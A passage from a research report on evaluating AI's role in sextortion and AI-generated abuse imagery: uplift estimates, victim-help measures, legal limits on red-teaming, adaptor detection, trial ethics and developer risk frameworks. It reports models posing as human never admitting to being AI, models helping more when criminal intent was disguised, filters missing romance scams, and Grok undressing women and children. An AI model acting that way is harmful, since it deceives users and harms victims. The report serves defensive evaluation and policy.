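| People approached | 2.5 | 1.8 to 3.5 |
| Share who reply | 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.15 |
| Share over whom the offender gains leverage | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.6 |
| Share who comply with the threat | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.25 |
| **People harmed** | **2.7** | **1.6 to 4.7** |

The range in the table combines the uncertainties on a logarithmic scale, assuming that errors in different trials are independent. If the same unrepresentative volunteers took part in every trial, the errors would be correlated and the range should be wider. Multiplying all the lowest values together and all the highest values together would give a range of 0.9 to 8.1, which is too wide because the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

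An ethical trial can't measure the last ratio. Evaluators would have to ask hotline staff and investigators to estimate it, then put a wide range around the estimate. Fabricated images need a separate calculation, because multiplying their effect into the same chain would count steps that never happened.

The 2.7 applies only to offenders who use the system. Its effect on the total depends on how common they are:

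**overall increase = adopters' share of all attempts × (ratio − 1)**

Here the adopters' share is measured before AI changes how many people they approach. If it is 20%, the number of victims rises by 34%, with a range of 11% to 74%. But nobody knows the share. If it could be anywhere from 5% to 40%, the increase could range from 9% to 68% even if the ratio were exactly 2.7. Not knowing how many offenders use AI would then add about as much uncertainty to the estimate as the trials do. Better trials alone wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about AI use, so some of the money might be better spent on examining seized devices.

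Evaluators should publish their forecast before the hotline figures come out. Reports of financial sextortion to NCMEC rose by about 37% in 2025 from all causes combined. Evaluators whose model had predicted a 74% rise that year from AI alone would need a good explanation for the difference, such as falling detection or a decline in other methods. A forecast of a 10% rise from AI would be hard to disprove, because changes in reporting can easily hide an effect of that size.

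The pattern of cases is a more sensitive check than the total. If AI helps offenders mainly by translating, reports should grow fastest where few teenagers read English. If it helps mainly by letting them contact more people, surveys should show more teenagers being approached by strangers, even if the share who comply doesn't change. If it helps mainly by producing fake images, cases should rise fastest among teenagers who have never shared a nude.

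Companies could help by releasing features to different regions at different times. Investigators could then compare reports linked to offenders across those regions, though organised groups would be the most likely to hide their location. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that phased releases are an underused source of evidence, since companies often can't give a new product to everybody at once anyway.

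### Measuring help for victims

An AI system that writes an offender's flirtatious messages may also be the first thing a frightened teenager asks for help. An evaluation that measures only misuse would miss that benefit and could reward a developer for making the system useless to victims.

Related research suggests that the benefit could be substantial. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026) compared sources of help with technology-facilitated abuse, such as stalking through someone's phone or accounts. The first relevant page from Google was one a person could act on for only 8% of about 2,800 queries. Claude, GPT and Gemini gave answers a person could act on for 46% to 88% of queries. A chatbot called HopeChat did so for only 6%, which shows that a chatbot with a supportive purpose doesn't necessarily give practical advice.

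Advice can be readable and actionable but still dangerous, for example if it leads a victim to confront a violent partner. Experts therefore need to grade the content, as they did for four models in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026). That evaluation used real questions but gave each model only one turn, whereas a teenager who has just received a threat will probably have several questions. *HelpBench* (2026) tests models' privacy, safety and security advice more generally.

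A sextortion test could show consenting adults an invented blackmail message, with no picture, and ask them to work out what is happening and where the victim should get help. Some participants would use web search and others the system being tested. Evaluators would record whether participants recognised the threat, how long they took to find a service that accepts people of the victim's age and country, and whether hotline staff considered the participants' plans safe. Age and country matter because a service for British children may not be able to help a 19-year-old man in Australia.

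The test should also count how many victims the system refuses to help. A 15-year-old's message about a nude picture and a threat contains many of the words that a safety filter uses to detect an abuser's request. If developers respond to a poor misuse score by tightening the filter, it may block more victims.

Another measure of defense is whether a system admits to being AI when someone sincerely asks. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* tested three models instructed to pose as human, asking each of five such questions 20 times per model. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the model was an AI. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the test is small enough to repeat with every release.

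Evaluators should report how much a system helps victims and how much it helps offenders separately, rather than subtracting one from the other to get a single score. Helping a thousand teenagers find a hotline doesn't undo the blackmail of a hundred others. Separate scores also let a developer look for changes that reduce misuse without making the system less useful to victims.

### Objections to this kind of evaluation

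**Proxies may not predict real abuse.** This is the most serious objection, because nobody can run the dangerous task to check. Vaccaro and colleagues propose validating proxies by scoring how similar tasks are on features such as the expertise and time they require, but this method is still only a sketch. The threshold in the main text is that a proxy must explain more than 25% of the variation in results, while the threshold in the appendix is a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%. With the illustrative numbers in their worked example, a proxy with no similarity to the real task would still have a 68% chance of counting as valid.

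Evaluators can partly get around this by comparing results across several proxies. If AI raises compliance with a survey request but not with a request to change messaging services, there is little reason to trust either result as a guide to blackmail. A similar increase across every harmless request would be stronger evidence, but only about winning trust. Evaluators would still have to use their judgement to estimate the effect of a threat. The objection applies less to measures of volume, because answering 40 people an hour is much the same work whatever the purpose.

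**Open models make any one system's uplift small.** This will often be true, and the trial includes the second condition to show it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and widely available, but also says that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm may follow. It recommends new tests when a model's training, tools or form of release changes materially. Ten developers could also each show, correctly, that their system adds almost nothing to the other nine, even though AI as a whole has changed the crime. And a free open model may be too hard to set up for a teenager who has never installed one. The trial should let participants set it up themselves, because that difficulty is part of the baseline.

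Refusal tests are cheaper than trials with people, and for nudification they may be almost all a developer needs. A company has no good reason to let its system undress a real person without consent, so it doesn't have to measure uplift before blocking the request. Refusal tests work less well for conversation because the harmful messages look innocent. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* tested three commercial safety filters on invented scam dialogues. One flagged 98% of the tax scams, but none identified a single romance scam in its friendly early stages. Mai and colleagues also found that models gave more help when a request hid its criminal purpose. A refusal test made up of openly criminal requests would therefore make a system look safer than it is. Developers could run refusal tests on every release and save trials with people for large changes in conversational ability.

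**Results could guide offenders.** Organised fraudsters would learn little from a finding that AI helps people handle more conversations, since some already use it that way. Working prompts, or a ranking of the systems least likely to refuse, would be more useful to them. Mai and colleagues share their prompts and detailed scoring rules only with verified researchers. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* withheld its agent's code and disclosed its findings to the main AI companies in August 2025, before publication.

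Secrecy also has drawbacks. One of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that companies often don't report whether participants had a day or a week to do the task, which makes the results nearly impossible to interpret. Evaluators can publish the conditions, group sizes, measures and uncertainty without helping anyone commit a crime. Whether to name the developer is a harder decision, because publicity puts pressure on a careless developer but also points offenders to its product. The best compromise seems to be a fixed deadline, which would give the developer a few weeks to repair the weakness before the evaluators published its name, whether or not it had done so.

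## Legal and ethical limits on testing, and what developers must test

Software testers usually look for a weakness by trying to exploit it, but doing this with sexual images of children can be a crime. Most countries outlaw making or possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM), often with no exception for research. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari et al., 2026) explains that in the United States even a failed attempt to generate CSAM is unlawful, whatever the tester's purpose. These laws restrict testing of fabricated images, where AI is most likely to give offenders an ability they didn't have before.

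### Proposals for a US safe harbour

In *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Mithani (2025) found that US federal law offered no protection to companies or researchers who test whether AI models can generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its own law on possessing CSAM, but a tester there could still face federal charges. An engineer at Thorn told Mithani that the organisation would do more testing if it knew which parts were legally risky. His team also has to wait for feedback from partners who are authorised to store the material.

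US law is less clear about images that show no real child. The Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual imagery in 2002, and Congress responded with a law that covers computer-generated images only if they are legally obscene, according to Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* That distinction is little help to someone testing for sextortion, because a blackmailer's fake shows a real, recognisable child, and federal law separately bans images altered to show an identifiable minor.

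Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, meaning a law that protects responsible testers from prosecution. The Justice Department could instead promise not to prosecute, as it did for good-faith computer security research in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw the promise. Because offenders might pose as testers, Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only a company's employees and contractors. But that would leave out academics who test a system without the company's permission, and companies could still avoid outside scrutiny.

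Pfefferkorn repeated her call after the Grok episode, according to Newser, and Congress does not appear to have acted since. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a blog post replying to her, agrees that the law should change but doubts that xAI is much interested in a safer model. Both points seem right. Legal risk may explain why a careful company tests too little, but Grok was altering photos in public, so xAI's staff could have noticed the problem without generating any images themselves.

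### Britain's defence for authorised testers

British developers had the same problem. In *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter to another member of the House of Lords, Home Office minister Hanson (2025) wrote that the law either blocked companies from testing or exposed them to significant legal risk, so they couldn't tell when their safeguards failed. The bill received Royal Assent as the Crime and Policing Act 2026 on 29 April, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

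The Act lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the government's announcement, names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but it protects no tester until ministers have made the regulations and authorised that tester. Ministers can also set conditions and charge fees, which may make authorisation harder to get for a small academic team than for a large company.

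The first version covered only CSAM. Hanson's amendments extended it to advice on grooming, extreme pornography and intimate images of adults, so authorised testers could examine conversation as well as images. In England and Wales, the list of offences includes sharing an intimate image but not threatening to share one. The omission probably matters little if an AI model plays the victim, since nobody is threatened, but it means the list does not cover a mock threat against a person.

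Tests with pictures of adults now carry legal risk too. Since 6 February 2026, it has been a crime in the UK to create or request an intimate image of an adult without their consent, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). A journalist who uploads a stranger's photo to see whether a service will turn it into a nude could therefore commit an offence. Using a consenting colleague's photo avoids that offence, though it may still harm the colleague.

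### Testing without making the image

As a lawful substitute for direct testing, Thorn suggests checking separately whether an image model can depict children and whether it can depict nude adults. Image models can combine concepts, so testers should assume that a model that can do both can also produce sexual images of children.

A model that passes this test may still be unsafe. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary results from a model whose developers had filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children. The model could still produce a combined image, a child wearing glasses, which served as a harmless stand-in. Any general-purpose model that can draw both family scenes and nude paintings will fail the test, so it is of little use for comparing companies' safeguards. Neither half of the test measures the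 ability to alter an existing photo, which is what a nudification tool does.

Developers can also check their training data with software that compares each file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so staff don't have to look at the pictures. Removing the matches can prevent further harm to the people in them. The check misses images that no hotline has catalogued, and Redmiles's results suggest that even heavy filtering doesn't reliably remove an ability from a model.

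Suriyakumar and colleagues developed a third approach for websites that host adaptors, small add-on files that specialise an image model in a particular style, person or kind of content. Some offenders make adaptors that target particular children. The method, called Gaussian probing, runs the adapted model on random noise and records its internal activity, but stops short of producing a picture. It then averages the recordings:

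**adaptor's signature = (response to noise 1 + response to noise 2 + … + response to noise m) ÷ m**

The researchers used 1,024 samples of noise for each adaptor. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the signatures of harmless adaptors from those of harmful ones. To test the method, they trained 1,000 adaptors on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography. They also examined adaptors from public websites and, through authorised organisations, some that offenders had specialised for CSAM. They report that the method reliably detected both kinds of harmful adaptor.

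A cruder method based on the adaptor's raw numbers sometimes did better on collections of pictures that the classifier was not trained on. Suriyakumar and colleagues think this is because the cruder method picked up quirks of the collections instead of their sexual content. If so, their own method should work better on new uploads.

Even an accurate method could be hard to use at scale. In an invented example, a website receives 100,000 adaptors in a month, 100 of them specialised for CSAM. If the method catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it produces 95 correct flags and 999 false ones. Fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. Staff couldn't settle doubtful cases by generating a picture, so the method is better suited to deciding which uploads to hold back than to accusing anyone. It also can't measure uplift, because it detects what an adaptor was trained on, not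 how convincing its images are.

Conversation is legally easier to test because most of the messages are innocent. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, guidance from the industry group Tech Coalition, recommends realistic, lawful tests that follow offenders' changing tactics and cover several languages.

### Ethics of trials with people

Studies of trust usually need some deception, because volunteers who know which partner is an AI system will treat it differently. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if a study has significant value and would not work without it. Researchers must explain the deception as early as they can and let participants withdraw their data. The code also forbids deceiving people about research that is likely to cause severe emotional distress, so a study can ask volunteers to install a harmless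 app but can't send them a realistic blackmail threat.

Some volunteers will have been victims. At the rate in the ten-country survey (14.5%), a trial with two groups of 290 people would include about 84 of them. Excluding them would spare them distress, but it would remove people whom offenders may be more likely to target again. A reasonable compromise is to warn everyone beforehand that the study concerns online manipulation, let people leave without giving a reason, and still pay those who leave.

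Nobody under 18 should be a target in these trials. A parent's consent doesn't change this, because researchers would still be practising a groomer's methods on a child. Adults aged 18 to 20 are the closest substitute. Teenagers can safely contribute to the other half of the evaluation by telling researchers what help they would look for and which answers they would trust.

Staff also need protection. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that judging harmful output, including intimate imagery, can be a substantial psychological burden. Evaluators can blur images by default, use software to do the first round of sorting, and let staff decline the work without penalty. These precautions also improve the data, because exhausted reviewers make more mistakes.

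Adult survivors should help choose the tasks and decide what counts as harm. They may notice things that researchers miss, for example that a chatbot's advice to "tell someone you trust" is useless to a girl whose blackmailer is her boyfriend. They should also have a say in how researchers use real abuse material. A detector trained on that material may protect other children, but the people in the pictures never agreed to share them. Researchers should pay survivors for this work and not expect them to retell what happened.

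Even keeping a detailed record of a successful test may be illegal. British law already bans possessing a manual on sexually abusing children. The 2026 Act extends that ban to advice on creating abuse images, though the extension was not among the parts of the Act that took effect in June. A tester could argue that he had a legitimate reason for keeping the record, but sharing the exact wording only with the developer would be safer.

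### What current rules require

| Rule | Main effect | Start | Must developers test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Platforms remove reported intimate images within 48 hours | May 2026 | No |
| UK removal duty | Platforms and search engines do the same | June 2026 | No |
| UK offence on nudification tools | Bans making or supplying them | June 2026 | Only indirectly |
| EU ban on nudification systems | Bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent | Due December 2026 | Only indirectly |
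| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Developers assess and reduce "systemic" risks | August 2025 | Yes, but not specifically for sextortion |

The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic fakes, or to threaten to publish them in order to coerce or extort someone. The Act also sets platforms a 48-hour deadline for removing published images, but the ban on threats addresses sextortion more directly. Offenders rarely post the image online, and some boys have died within hours of the first message, so a deadline that starts after publication comes too late for them. Still, a teenager who knows that platforms must remove an image may find the threat less frightening.

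Britain has gone further by making it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to make or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images of adults, if a reasonable person would consider that the tool was for that use. The Home Office's guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), appeared only in October, so it is too early to judge enforcement. For acts abroad, the offence covers UK nationals and British companies, so many foreign operators may be out of reach. A separate offence covers tools made for CSAM, including possessing them, but it did not take effect in June.

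A supplier charged with the nudification offence can defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use. This comes close to a testing duty, because a company could hardly prove it had taken those steps if it had never checked whether its system undresses people. But the offence might not cover a general image editor with weak safeguards if a reasonable person wouldn't see it as a nudification tool.

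EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to add their ban to the AI Act, and companies had until 2 December to comply. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing sexual fakes without consent or threatening to share them to coerce someone.

The AI Act is also the closest thing to a general testing law. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. The accompanying code of practice names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must consider other risks too, but they have wide discretion to decide that sextortion isn't a "systemic" risk.

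British ministers have not made testing compulsory. The NSPCC said it should be, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. When an MP asked about a legal requirement, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, ruled nothing out but made no commitment. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that in October the government proposed powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that in December the business secretary rejected mandatory independent testing of the most advanced models, warning that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone.

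That warning has some force for large trials with people, which are slow and expensive, but much less for refusal tests. A company would be unlikely to leave the British market because it had to show that its image editor refuses to make nude images from photos of strangers.

### Where developers' own rules place sextortion

Large AI developers publish frameworks that set danger thresholds. If a model crosses one, the company promises stronger safeguards or a delay. Companies revise these documents often, so the dates matter:

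| Framework | Harms with formal thresholds | Place of persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Removed as a tracked category |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, harmful manipulation | Has its own threshold |
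| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, AI research | No threshold |

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion. The company has since dropped that category, and with it the commitment to measure how persuasive each new model is and to act if one reached a set level. It still addresses persuasion through usage policies, rules for how its models behave, and investigations of misuse, which produce its reports on scam networks.

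Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction, with a manipulation threshold for models that could be misused to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause harm on a severe scale. Sextortion could meet this threshold because it involves manipulation over many messages. That depends on whether Google adds up the harm from many small cases or looks for one large event, such as a manipulated election.

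Developers mostly address child safety in usage policies and in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's cards give the share of answers that stay within its rules on sexual content involving minors, among other categories. Anthropic's cards describe child-safety tests that use single questions and longer conversations. A spokesperson told Mithani that in-house experts also test for child sexual exploitation material. These tests can catch a model that complies with an obvious request, but they don't measure how many more conversations an offender could handle with the model's help.

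### Whether a common crime needs a danger threshold

OpenAI's thresholds cover only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sextortion falls far short of this in both deaths and money. Dozens of under-18s are known to have died by suicide, and most young victims who pay lose fairly small sums. A model could double the number of victims without reaching either threshold, unless lasting psychological harm counts as grave injury.

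People who want a threshold for such crimes can reply that frequent harms add up. If a model creates a 0.1% yearly chance of an event that harms a million people, the expected number of victims is 1,000 a year. A model that helped blackmailers reach 10,000 more teenagers would harm ten times as many, with far less uncertainty. The comparison isn't exact, since a deadly pandemic is much worse per victim than most blackmail, but it shows why rarity and size alone shouldn't decide which harms a company measures. For example, xAI published a risk framework centred on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control four months before the Grok episode, and it did not prevent the mass undressing of women and children.

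Companies also have good reasons to keep these thresholds for catastrophes. A company can ban a blackmailer or repair a safeguard after release, but it can't recall a virus. Sextortion also needs little skill, so today's chatbots may already exceed any threshold for conversational ability that a company could sensibly set, and a threshold that every model crosses is no reason to hold back a particular one. A threshold is also useful only if tests can show that a model has crossed it, which is difficult when detecting a small rise in compliance takes thousands of participants.

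The second set of arguments is stronger against delaying a release than against measuring the harm. For common crimes, a framework could attach smaller consequences than a delay. For example, if a trial showed that a new model let one operator handle three times as many useful conversations, the developer could promise to have a system in place before launch to detect accounts that run many invented identities. Image tools need a simpler rule. A developer can publish a maximum failure rate for requests to undress people and keep the editing feature switched off until the system meets it.
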